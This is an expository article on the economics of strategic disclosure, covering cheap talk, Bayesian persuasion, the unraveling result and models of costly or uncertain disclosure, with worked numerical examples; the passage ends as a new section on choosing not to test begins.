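# Strategic disclosure, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion: what can be inferred from what an interested party chooses to reveal

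## How the models of interested senders are set up

The theory of strategic communication, a branch of economics, studies people who know something, care what somebody else does about it, and can choose what to tell that person. A used-car seller and a company with the results of its own drug trial are both in this position. Economists call the informed party the *sender* and the party who must act the *receiver*. The sender in these models cannot pay or threaten the receiver, and can change her behaviour only by giving her information, which *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) calls persuasion.

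The receiver knows that the sender wants something from her, and she must work out what she can still infer from the sender's message.

### A product that may be unsafe

Suppose a manufacturer sells a product that is either safe or unsafe, and knows which. The buyer knows only that one in three products of this kind is safe. The manufacturer wants her to buy in either case, but she wants to buy only if the product is safe.

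The *state* is the fact the receiver cares about but does not know, here whether the product is safe. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to safety before hearing anything, here 1/3, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives to it afterwards.

Suppose the buyer gains 1 from buying a safe product, loses 1 from buying an unsafe one, and gets 0 if she doesn't buy. If the product is safe with probability p, her expected payoff from buying is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so she buys when p is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and the example follows *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) in assuming that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. With a prior of 1/3 she does not buy, so the maker has a reason to communicate.

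These numbers also come from an experiment in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019). One ball was drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

Now let the product go through a test. Every safe product passes it, and so does one unsafe product in four. Bayes' rule gives the buyer's posterior after a pass:

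P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / P(pass) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

Of 300 products, 100 are safe and all of them pass. Of the 200 unsafe ones, 50 pass, so 100 of the 150 products that pass are safe. The buyer buys after a pass, and after a fail she knows the product is unsafe.

Suppose now that there is no test and the maker tells her that the product is safe. She again needs to know how often makers of safe products say this and how often makers of unsafe products do. If every maker of a safe product makes the claim and one in four makers of unsafe products does, the claim is as informative as the test. If every maker makes it, whether or not the product is safe, her posterior stays at (1/3)/1 = 1/3. But makers choose these frequencies, so she has to deduce them from what makers stand to gain.

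### Equilibrium

Game theorists model this deduction with perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines by three requirements. The sender's strategy, which gives a message for each state, must be his best choice given how the receiver responds. The receiver's strategy, which gives an action for each message, must be her best choice given her beliefs. Her beliefs must follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

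If a buyer believes every claim of safety and buys, a maker with an unsafe product gains by claiming safety too. Once makers do this, the claim leaves the probability that the product is safe at 1/3, and she should not buy. Her belief is wrong given how the makers behave, so this is not an equilibrium.

The definition says "wherever the rule applies" because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero if the receiver got a message that no maker ever sends. After such a message, the receiver may believe anything, provided that her action makes sense given the belief. What she would believe can sustain an equilibrium, because it determines whether the sender is tempted to send the message. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that this freedom is why many such games have several equilibria. For games in which senders cannot lie, he adds the natural restriction that the receiver may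 give positive probability only to states in which the sender could have sent the message she received.

In a *separating* equilibrium, the sender sends a different message in each state, so the receiver learns the state exactly. In a *pooling* equilibrium, the sender sends the same message in every state, so the receiver learns nothing. Many equilibria lie between these two extremes.

These models assume that the receiver knows the prior, knows what the sender wants, and reasons correctly from both. Whether real buyers do so is an empirical question.

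### Can the receiver check, and can the sender commit?

Most of the models differ in their answers to two questions.

The models differ in whether claims are *verifiable*, meaning that they come with evidence the sender can show or withhold but cannot fake. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, has in mind evidence such as an audited financial statement. Some evidence works in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she has at least a certain level of skill by playing at that level, but she cannot prove that she is no better, since the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose.

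The other is whether the sender can *commit*, meaning that he can fix how his messages will depend on the state before he learns the state. Without commitment, the sender sees the state and picks whatever message suits him, and then the receiver acts. With commitment, the sender first chooses a *signal*, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver sees the rule. Chance then determines the state and the message. The test above is a signal, and so is a school's grading policy, which Kamenica and Gentzkow give as a real-world example of commitment. They also cite clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want a major medical journal to consider the results.

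Fréchette and colleagues built a game that contains the main models as special cases. The grid below shows these models and the outcome each predicts for the safe-product numbers.

| | Sender picks the message after learning the state | Sender fixes the rule before learning the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims are verifiable** | Disclosure game: the buyer learns everything | Same outcome as Bayesian persuasion |
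| **Claims are not verifiable** | Cheap talk: the buyer learns nothing | Bayesian persuasion: the buyer learns part |

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced disclosure games in separate 1981 papers. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs and commit nobody to anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow developed the model of Bayesian persuasion.

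In the lower right cell, the buyer learns something even though nobody checks the claims, because she knows the rule that produced the message and the maker cannot depart from it. Commitment makes the message credible, as evidence does in a disclosure game. In the upper right cell, the maker has both commitment and verifiable claims, and in this example verifiability does not change the outcome. He cannot label an unsafe product safe, but he can get the same sales by committing to leave certain products unlabelled.

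A sender who can commit reveals less than one who cannot when claims are verifiable, but more when they are unverifiable. Fréchette and colleagues warn that this clear contrast depends on having only two states and two actions, and on how they choose among equilibria.

The literature's terms can confuse a newcomer. Milgrom's "persuasion games" are disclosure games, without the commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume. Sobel (2007) uses "signal" for an individual message, while the later literature uses it for the whole rule that generates messages.

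The grid also leaves out an older kind of model, in which messages are informative because they are difficult to send. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can learn about a worker's ability from their education because schooling is easier for able workers, and less able workers would not gain enough from imitating them to justify the effort. Messages in the grid are not difficult to send in this way, except that the upper row bans false claims.

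The ban on false claims is a matter of degree. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who loses utility by misreporting, with the size of the loss scaled by a number k. At k = 0 his model is cheap talk. Sobel (2019) writes the disclosure game as the opposite extreme, with a penalty for false claims so large that no sender would make one.

### Withholding, vagueness and lying

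A speaker can be less than candid in several ways, and the models treat them differently. Two states are too few to show this, so suppose instead that the buyer cares how many units in a thousand overheat, and the maker knows the number is 6. The maker can withhold the number by saying nothing, be vague and say "fewer than ten", or lie and say "two".

Sobel (2019) makes these distinctions precise by treating the meaning of a claim as a set of states. "Fewer than ten" means the set from 0 to 9. A claim is true if its set contains the actual state and a lie if it does not. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. Silence, taken literally, corresponds to the set of all possible numbers, so withholding is the most extreme form of vagueness. When there are only two states, withholding and vagueness are the same, since the only vague claim is "safe or unsafe".

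In a disclosure game, the sender cannot lie, but he may withhold information and can usually be vague. Some versions are stricter, such as the game of Fréchette and colleagues, in which he either proves the state or sends an empty message.

Cheap talk allows all three. The difference between them matters less there than one might expect, because words in a cheap-talk equilibrium get their meaning from how the sender uses them. Sobel shows that every equilibrium outcome of the Crawford and Sobel model can arise from claims that are true but incomplete. If the receiver learns something useful in an equilibrium, the words can also be swapped so that the sender lies and the receiver learns just as much.

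In Bayesian persuasion, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can neither hide nor distort a result once it exists, so the sender can be vague only through the design of the test. A maker who would like the buyer to know less chooses a coarser test, or none. An unsafe product may still pass, and reporting the pass is truthful if "pass" means only that the product passed this test. But if the maker has committed to a rule that attaches the word "safe" to some unsafe products, calling one of them "safe" is a lie by Sobel's definition, even though the buyer knows the rule and discounts the word accordingly.

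Sobel distinguishes lying from deception. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. For example, an inflated letter of recommendation contains lies but deceives nobody if every reader discounts it. A sender can also deceive without lying, as when a manufacturer stays vague about a number he could have proved exactly.

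### Why she is right on average and still open to influence

Sobel's kind of deception can happen in equilibrium, to a receiver who makes no mistakes. Yet there is a firm limit on it: the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, equals her prior. In the test above,

P(pass) × P(safe | pass) + P(fail) × P(safe | fail) = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. The first term is the probability that a product is safe and passes, and the second is the probability that it is safe and fails, so they add up to the probability that it is safe. The same sum works for any set of messages, including messages from a sender who chose his strategy purely for his own benefit. A maker therefore cannot raise a rational buyer's confidence in safety on average, because any messages that raise it must be offset by others that lower it.

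Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior. They prove that a sender who can commit to a signal can produce any such distribution.

The limit protects the buyer over many cases, but a single result can still mislead her. When one of the 50 unsafe products passes, she gives a probability of 2/3 to its being safe. Her beliefs are still well calibrated in Kamenica's sense, because two thirds of all the products to which she gives that probability are safe. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that the probability she gives to the true state does not fall on average, whichever state is true. When the product is safe, her probability that it is safe rises from 1/3 to 2/3. When it is unsafe, her probability that it is unsafe rises from 2/3 to an average of 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1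 = 5/6.

The maker can gain from the test without changing the buyer's average belief, because he cares about what she does, and her action does not change in proportion to her belief. Without the test she never buys. With it, half of all products pass, and she buys those. Her belief that a product is safe falls from 1/3 to 0 when it fails, but this loses the maker no sales, since she would not have bought at 1/3 either. With a perfect test he would sell only the third of products that are safe, so he prefers the lenient one. She gains from the lenient test too. She buys half the time, and each purchase is worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 to her, so she gets 1/6 per product, compared with 0 with no test and 1/3 with a perfect one.

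The averaging rule applies when the expectation is taken under the same prior that is being updated. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2021) shows what happens when two people have different priors. Under certain conditions on how the states and results are ordered, each should expect better information to pull the other's estimate towards their own. Suppose an engineer believes that the product is safe with probability 2/3, the buyer still believes 1/3, and both accept the test's pass rates. The engineer expects a pass with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, so she expects the buyer's posterior to average 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. With a perfect test, she would expect it to average 2/3, which is her own prior. A maker who sincerely thinks better of his product than his customers do can therefore expect evidence to raise their opinion of it.

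The rule also works only if the buyer is right about how the messages arise. Suppose she believes that one in four unsafe products passes the test, when in fact all of them do. Every product then passes, so she gives each one a 2/3 chance of being safe and buys all 300, of which 100 are safe.

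## The unraveling result: why silence is read as bad news

In a disclosure game about a product that is either safe or unsafe, the buyer can infer from silence that the product is unsafe, because a maker who could prove it safe would do so. With more than two states, the inference takes several steps, because a sender in the middle of the range may stay silent to pass for something better.

### Five grades

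Suppose a product has a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and its maker holds a certificate showing the grade. He can show it or say nothing. The buyer pays whatever she expects the grade to be.

She might first value a silent maker's product at the average grade, which is 3. Makers of grades 4 and 5 would then do better to show their certificates, so she has to reconsider which makers would stay silent.

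| Grades she thinks are silent | Her price after silence | Makers who would rather disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At the end, only a maker of grade 1 has no reason to disclose, because he gets 1 whether or not he shows his certificate. The buyer learns the grade in every case. Economists call this chain of reasoning *unraveling*.

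The rows are steps in the buyer's reasoning, and she can work through them all before she meets any maker. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, stresses that she doesn't need to know from experience what silent sellers sold. She only has to ask which seller would profit from saying nothing.

Makers as a group gain nothing from this disclosure. If nobody could show a certificate, every maker would get 3. With certificates, each gets his own grade, and the grades also average 3. A maker who disliked risk and did not yet know his grade would prefer that certificates did not exist, but once he learned that his grade was good, he would gain by proving it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the sender would do best on average if the receiver learned nothing, yet every equilibrium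 reveals everything.

### Why no group can stay silent together

If each maker can prove his grade at no cost, the buyer learns the grade in every equilibrium, however many grades there are and whatever their probabilities.

To prove it, suppose that makers of two or more different grades stay silent. By Bayes' rule, the buyer then pays a weighted average of their grades, with positive weight on each. This average is below the highest grade, so the best maker in the group gets less than his grade. He could get his full grade by showing the certificate, so he would not have stayed silent. The same argument rules out any other message shared by makers of different grades.

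Therefore, makers of at most one grade stay silent, and that grade has to be the lowest. If only makers of grade 3 stayed silent, the buyer would pay 3 for a product whose grade wasn't disclosed, so makers of grades 1 and 2 would stay silent too.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the result another way, using the fact that a rational buyer's expectations average to her prior expectation. Each maker can prove his grade, so none accepts a price below it. The grades average 3, so the prices must too. If any maker got more than his grade, the average price would be above 3, so each maker gets exactly his grade.

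When quality can take any value in a range, the step-by-step argument never finishes. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, Jiang considers a firm whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The price of a firm whose manager stays silent falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. To find the limit, let v be the value below which managers stay silent. A manager exactly at v must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns v, and staying silent, which earns v/2, the average of the values below v. These are equal only when v = 0.

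The proof also relies on the buyer responding to evidence when she sees it. Milgrom points out that the buyer could resolve to ignore the salesman, and he could tell her nothing useful. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing strategy alone, but it would require her to disregard a certificate of grade 5 if he showed her one. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes this, as does the closely related sequential equilibrium that Milgrom uses.

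### How the result developed

The starting point was the "lemons" problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer a price based on average quality, and owners of good cars may keep them. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) considered certification as an alternative to leaving the market. Using labour-market examples, Viscusi found that certification "unravels from the top down".

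Two years later, Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied disclosure in takeovers, where a bidder may know more than the shareholders whose shares he wants to buy. Grossman describes his 1981 result as a generalization of theirs. In the 1981 model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers already disclose voluntarily.

He thought this fairly obvious where new sellers can enter freely, since good ones will distinguish themselves from bad ones. He showed that it also holds for a monopolist who deals with the buyer only once, and who therefore has the most to gain from misleading her.

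Grossman extended the idea to quality that a seller cannot easily describe or prove, such as how well he built a car. Suppose that a car is worth 10 to the buyer if it runs and 4 if it breaks down. With a warranty that pays 6 after a breakdown, she is willing to pay 10 whatever the risk. If the car breaks down with probability b, the maker earns 10 − 6b on average. Without a warranty, the car's average value to her is also 10(1 − b) + 4b = 10 − 6b, so the maker gains by leaving out the warranty only if he can charge more than the car is worth. The buyer can work this out without knowing b, so she refuses to buy a car without one.

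Milgrom formulated the argument as a game and let the buyer choose how much to buy. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data, can report or conceal each one, and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. Milgrom also suggested applying the model to regulation and courtroom battles.

### Vague but true statements

So far the maker has either shown his certificate or said nothing, but Grossman and Milgrom both allow him to make any true statement, however vague. In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100, and he tells the buyer that there are at least six. The buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price.

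With the five grades, she likewise reads "at least 3" as 3. She also reads "3 or 5" as 3, since a maker of grade 5 would have said "5". In general, she assumes the worst grade the statement allows. If the maker in the earlier overheating example says "fewer than ten" units in a thousand overheat, she assumes nine. If the true figure is 6, he does better to say "6" or "at most 6".

She has to be this skeptical because a more generous reading would lead her to overpay. If she treated "3 or 5" as worth 4, all makers of grade 3 would say it, while makers of grade 5 would still prove their grade. She would then be paying 4 for products of grade 3.

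So the maker doesn't need to be able to prove his exact grade. *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) shows that when the sender always wants the receiver to think more highly of him, he only needs to be able to prove that he is at least as good as he really is. The pianist who can demonstrate her skill but cannot prove its upper limit is in this position, and her best performance reveals how good she is. Being able to prove only upper limits, such as "at most 4", would be useless. A maker of grade 5 could not separate himself from the rest, so all of them could stay silent and get 3, and nobody would gain by speaking.

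### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on five premises about the sender, the evidence and the receiver.

- The receiver knows that the sender is informed. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If he might not have, silence could be innocent.
- Disclosure is free. If a certificate costs money, a maker may stay silent because it would not raise his price by enough to cover the cost.
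- The sender cannot fake evidence. Grossman notes that a guarantee can do this work, because buyers will treat a seller who refuses to guarantee a claim as if he had said nothing. The premise is stronger than some versions of the result need. In Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the sender learns in secret and can misreport to a limited extent, and a fully skeptical receiver still learns everything the sender has discovered.
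- The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push her. Otherwise she can't tell what the worst case is.
- She reasons about silence, and the sender expects her to. If she simply takes a silent maker's product to be average, makers of low grades can hide.

### When the receiver does not know what the sender wants

Suppose a mayor must choose the size of a bridge. A consultant has measured how much traffic it would carry and can show her the measurement or withhold it. The traffic level is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The best size for the town equals the traffic level, so she builds to the level she expects. Half of all consultants want the bridge to be as large as possible and half want it as small as possible, whatever the traffic, and she cannot tell which kind she has hired.

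If she knew he wanted a large bridge, she would read silence as a count of 1, and if she knew he wanted a small one, she would read it as a count of 5. She doesn't know which he wants, so suppose she builds size 3 when he says nothing. A consultant who wants a large bridge then reveals a count of 4 or 5 and hides a 1 or 2, and one who wants a small bridge does the opposite. The hidden counts are 1, 2, 4 and 5, all equally likely, so their average is 3 and her response is correct.

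Consultants with a count of 3 get the same bridge whether or not they reveal the count. If they reveal it, she hears nothing in two cases out of five, and she builds the wrong size both times. Being more suspicious does not help. If she built size 1 after silence, every consultant who wanted a small bridge would hide any count above 1. If she built size 5, every consultant who wanted a large one would hide any count below 5.

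The fourth premise is still stricter than necessary, because the sender need not always want to move the receiver's action in the same direction. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, generalize the result to senders whose preferred action depends on the state. Mathis restates their conditions and extends them to cases where the sender can prove only part of what he knows. He gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient before the patient authorizes surgery. Both want more surgery for a more serious condition, but the doctor wants less than the patient does in mild cases and more in serious ones.

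Suppose, for example, that severity runs from 1 to 5 and the patient wants an amount of surgery equal to the severity. For those five severities the doctor wants 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, and he prefers amounts closer to these. If he withholds the diagnosis, she assumes a severity of 3. A doctor who has found a severity of 1 wants no surgery, so he would rather reveal the 1 than let her authorize 3. A doctor who has found a 5 wants 6, so he would also rather reveal it than have her authorize 3. The same holds for 2 and 4. The skeptical reading of silence here is 3, the middle of the scale, because at that severity the patient and the doctor want the same amount of surgery.

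Seidmann and Winter assume that both parties want a higher action in higher states. They also assume that the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does, always wants a lower one, or, like the doctor, wants a lower one in low states and a higher one in high states. Under these conditions, if the sender can prove whichever state is true, the receiver learns the state in every equilibrium.

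In general, full disclosure requires a *worst-case inference*, a reading of each message that no sender able to send it would prefer to the truth about himself. Ali and colleagues describe a game in which none exists. It can be pictured as a manager assigning a worker to one of two posts, who wants to put him in the one that suits him. A worker suited to the first post gets a payoff of 0 there and 1/2 in the second. A worker suited to the second gets 1/2 there and 1 in the first. Each therefore prefers the post that suits the other. If the manager gives silent workers the first post, those suited to the second stay silent, and if she gives them the second, those suited to the first do. If she places silent workers by tossing a coin, both kinds get more on average than they would by revealing the truth.

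According to Mathis, Francesco Giovannoni and Daniel Seidmann proved in 2007 that when the sender can prove any true statement, a fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when no two types of sender would each prefer to be mistaken for the other. The bridge example fails this condition too, because a consultant who wants a large bridge and has counted 1 would like the mayor to think he had counted 5, while a consultant who wants a small bridge and has counted 5 would like her to think he had counted 1.

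Other extensions relax different assumptions. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, keeps the assumption that the sender always wants more. Wu finds that if the sender can prove every true statement, full disclosure is the only outcome for any receiver with diminishing marginal utility. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (2014) gives conditions for full disclosure that also apply to voters who deliberate before they vote.

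### When the sender gains nothing by being identified

The proof works only if the best member of any silent group gains by being identified. A maker of a grade 5 product does, because he then collects its full value. But the best member may not gain when the receiver sets the terms after hearing the sender, as in the situations Ali and colleagues study.

Their main example reverses the usual roles of buyer and seller. A customer knows what a product is worth to him and can prove it, and a monopolist then sets a take-it-or-leave-it price. If he proves that it is worth 5 to him, the monopolist charges 5 and he gains nothing. The same is true of any other value, so no customer benefits from revealing exactly what he would pay.

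Suppose a monopolist's product is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to a customer with equal probability, and costs her nothing to supply. If all customers stay silent about their values, her best price is 3, which three in five will pay, for an average profit of 1.8 per customer. Customers with values of 4 and 5 gain 1 and 2, so the average customer gains 0.6. This is an equilibrium because if a customer instead makes a true statement about his value, she can assume the highest value it allows and charge that, leaving him with no gain. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if she charges 5 to anyone who stays silent.

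An equilibrium between these extremes is better for both sides than silence. Customers with values of 1 and 2 prove "at most 2", and the others prove "at least 3". She earns the same from the first group at a price of 1 or 2, and charges 1 if she breaks the tie in the customers' favour, as in the earlier examples. Her best price for the second group is 3. Everybody now buys, her average profit rises to 2.2, and the average customer's gain rises to 0.8.

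Ali and colleagues prove a general result for such cases. Suppose the sender never strictly gains by fully revealing himself, every message has a worst-case type for the receiver to assume, no single type is too likely, and a technical continuity condition holds. Then any pair of average payoffs that the two sides could get if the sender committed to a signal in advance can also be reached, at least approximately, in some equilibrium of the disclosure game. Complete silence, full disclosure and many outcomes in between are all possible, so the theory no longer predicts a single meaning for silence.

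The difference from Grossman's model is who captures the gains from trade. Grossman's seller charges the most that the buyer will pay, so he profits from proving high quality. Unraveling can fail even when the receiver does not have all the bargaining power. If a coin toss decides whether the customer or the monopolist names the price, the customer's disclosure matters only when the monopolist names it, and revealing his value then still gains him nothing.

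Insurance is a practical case. A customer who proves his exact risk to a monopoly insurer will get an offer that leaves him no better off than without insurance. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers who were free to disclose their results would effectively be forced to. Ali and colleagues find that this pressure can arise but doesn't have to. In their model, the freedom to disclose leaves customers better off in some equilibria and worse off in others, so the case for a ban depends on which equilibrium the market would reach.

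## Why silence can remain ambiguous: costs, uninformed senders and untested products

The unraveling argument assumes that disclosure is free and that the buyer knows the maker has something to disclose. If either premise fails, some makers stay silent in equilibrium, and even a buyer who reasons perfectly can't tell exactly what their silence means.

In the examples below, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects. If she learned nothing, she would pay 1/2.

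### When proof costs money

Suppose every maker knows his quality but must pay 0.1 to prove it. If the buyer paid silent makers the average of 0.5, those with quality above 0.6 would gain by disclosing. The others average 0.3, so makers above 0.4 would disclose too. The average among those still silent would then be 0.2, so makers above 0.3 would also disclose. The cutoff keeps falling by smaller and smaller steps towards 0.2. Silent makers then have an average quality of 0.1, and a maker with a quality of 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether he stays silent or pays for proof.

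For any disclosure cost c, let t be the quality at which a maker is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. He earns t − c if he discloses and t/2, the average quality below t, if he stays silent. Setting these equal gives t = 2c, so nobody discloses once c reaches 1/2.

Robert Verrecchia analysed this kind of model in 1983, a year after a related paper by Boyan Jovanovic. When proof costs 0.1, every silent maker gets 0.1. Makers with quality below 0.1 gain from this, because their products are worth less. Those between 0.1 and 0.2 get less than their products are worth, but proof would leave them with even less. Those above 0.2 pay for proof and get the full value. The buyer overpays for some silent makers' products and underpays for others, but breaks even on average.

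Four makers in five pay for proof, so makers spend 0.08 on average. When disclosure was free, a law requiring it added nothing. Here it would raise the average cost to 0.1, and the buyer would still only break even, because she uses the information only to set a price. The law would need another benefit to justify it, such as letting her avoid products that don't suit her.

The cost of disclosure can also be the harm a firm suffers when competitors or others learn what it knows, which economists call a *proprietary* cost. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides, that such costs may fall over time and lower the disclosure threshold. If the cost fell from 0.1 to 0.05, makers with quality between 0.1 and 0.2 would start to disclose, so worse news would come out later.

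### When the maker may have nothing to show

Costs cannot explain every silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings, such as annual earnings forecasts. In his model, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information. The manager can show a forecast if he has one, but he cannot prove that he has none. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the model in 1988.

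Let p be the probability that a maker knows his quality and can prove it for free, and let t be the price after silence. An informed maker discloses if his quality is above t. The silent makers are therefore the uninformed, who make up 1 − p of all makers and average 1/2, and the informed makers below t, who make up pt of all makers and average t/2. The price has to equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

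t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If p is 0.75, the square root of 1 − p is 1/2 and t is 1/3. Of 1,200 makers, 300 don't know their quality and 900 do. A third of those 900, or 300 makers, have quality below 1/3 and stay silent. Their average quality is 1/6, while the 300 uninformed makers, who are also silent, average 1/2. The two groups are the same size, so the average quality of all silent makers is 1/3.

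Makers who hide bad news get 1/3 for products worth 1/6 on average. Uninformed makers also get 1/3, though the buyer would pay them 1/2 if they could prove that they knew nothing. The uninformed therefore pay for the gains of those who hide. Makers who disclose get what their products are worth, and the buyer again breaks even on average.

The formula also gives the number of silent makers, which is √(1 − p) of the total.

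| Makers who know their quality | Price after silence | Makers who stay silent | Silent makers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the price after silence falls to 0 and unraveling returns, but slowly. Even when only one maker in a hundred is uninformed, nine others can hide. Jiang describes the uninformed as the source of a "benefit of doubt" for makers with bad news.

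When proof costs 0.1, the buyer knows that a silent maker's quality is below 0.2, but in the model where the maker may be uninformed, a silent maker could have any quality up to 1.

### Costs that the buyer cannot see

In 2001, Verrecchia, in *Essays on Disclosure*, could identify no unifying theory of disclosure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, propose one for cases in which the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be high. They give each sender a disclosure cost that he knows and the receiver doesn't. A maker who has no information is then simply one whose cost is infinite. If P is the price after silence, a maker with quality x and cost c discloses when x − c is at least P, so the price has to satisfy

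P = average quality of the makers for whom x < P + c.

Verrecchia's model is the case in which every maker has the same disclosure cost, and Dye's is the case in which that cost is zero with probability p and infinite otherwise.

Suppose that half of all makers can disclose for free and the other half must pay 0.2. The equation then gives a price after silence of about 0.14. Makers with no cost disclose if their quality is above 0.14, and the others only if it is above 0.34. About 24% of makers stay silent, compared with 20% when everyone's cost is 0.1. Uncertainty about costs therefore reduces disclosure here, even though the average cost is the same. A maker with quality 0.2 discloses if it can do so for free, while one with quality 0.3 stays silent if it would have to pay.

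Bertomeu and colleagues prove that if the lowest possible quality is 0, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when no maker's cost of disclosing is greater than his quality. The buyer can sustain this equilibrium by assuming that a silent maker's quality is 0. A fixed cost of 0.1 rules it out, because a maker with quality 0.05 would lose money by disclosing.

A cost that rises with quality can allow full disclosure. Suppose disclosure costs a maker 30% of his quality, perhaps because competitors copy better products more eagerly. If silence earned 0.5, a maker with quality 1 would disclose and keep 0.7. Makers with slightly lower quality would then disclose too, and so on down to quality 0. Full disclosure is therefore the only equilibrium, even though nearly every maker pays for it.

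At 60% there are two equilibria. If the buyer assumes the worst about silence, every maker discloses and keeps 40% of his quality rather than getting nothing. But if everyone stays silent, each gets 0.5, and even the best maker would keep only 0.4 by disclosing. To choose between such equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues use neologism-proofness, a test Joseph Farrell proposed for cheap talk. Suppose that in the full-disclosure equilibrium a maker asks the buyer to treat silent makers as average. Every maker would gain if she agreed, so those who would ask are average as a group, and she has reason to believe him. Full disclosure therefore fails the test, as it does whenever there is also an equilibrium in which some makers stay silent.

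Whether senders stay silent also depends on the distribution of quality. When very bad outcomes are common enough, the best member of any silent group can be so far above the group's average that he will pay a substantial cost to disclose. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which quality has no lower limit and no fixed disclosure cost below 1 can keep any group of senders silent.

They also apply the model to managers' earnings forecasts, using 19,060 firm-year observations. With a single fixed cost, or with Dye's uninformed managers, no firm would publish news below a certain threshold, but real firms often publish bad news. They estimate an average disclosure cost of 1.8 standard deviations of earnings surprises, with a standard deviation of 4.0 in the same units. Since they assume costs are normally distributed, about a third of firms have a negative cost, meaning they would gain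 from disclosing even if it did not affect their price.

These numbers depend on the assumption that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the data do not determine the average cost. "Cost" here also includes every unobserved reason for speaking or staying silent, so the large spread may partly reflect how little the news explains about which firms publish forecasts.

### When a rival is listening too

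News that pleases investors may also attract a competitor. Suppose a manager knows his firm's value, which is between 0 and 1, and wants a high share price. A rival will enter the market if it believes the firm is worth at least 0.7, and its entry would reduce the firm's value by 0.5. A firm worth 0.6 can disclose its value and get a price of 0.6, but a firm worth 0.8 would get only 0.3 if it disclosed.

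In one equilibrium, investors pay 0.4 for a silent firm. Firms worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and so do firms worth between 0.7 and 0.9, because disclosure would attract the rival and leave them with less than 0.4. Two thirds of the silent firms are in the lower range and average 0.2, while the rest average 0.8. Together they average 0.4, so the price is right and the rival stays out. Firms between 0.4 and 0.7 disclose because doing so doesn't attract the rival, and firms above 0.9 disclose because they keep more than 0.4 even with competition. Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model of a firm facing a strategic opponent can also produce silence in two separate ranges, with disclosure between them.

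Investors who know about the rival should therefore not assume that a silent firm has bad news. A firm could also stay silent about good news because a regulator would cap its prices if its profits looked high.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example, since no firm loses more than it is worth. In another 1990 model, Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton found that the threat of entry can encourage disclosure. If the rival would enter unless it heard bad news, a weak firm gains by proving that the market is unattractive. A strong firm can't keep the rival out by staying silent, so it has no reason to hide its good news from investors.

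### Choosing not to know

In the cases so far, chance determines whether a maker is informed. But makers often decide whether to test their products, and Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that disclosure rules affect this decision.

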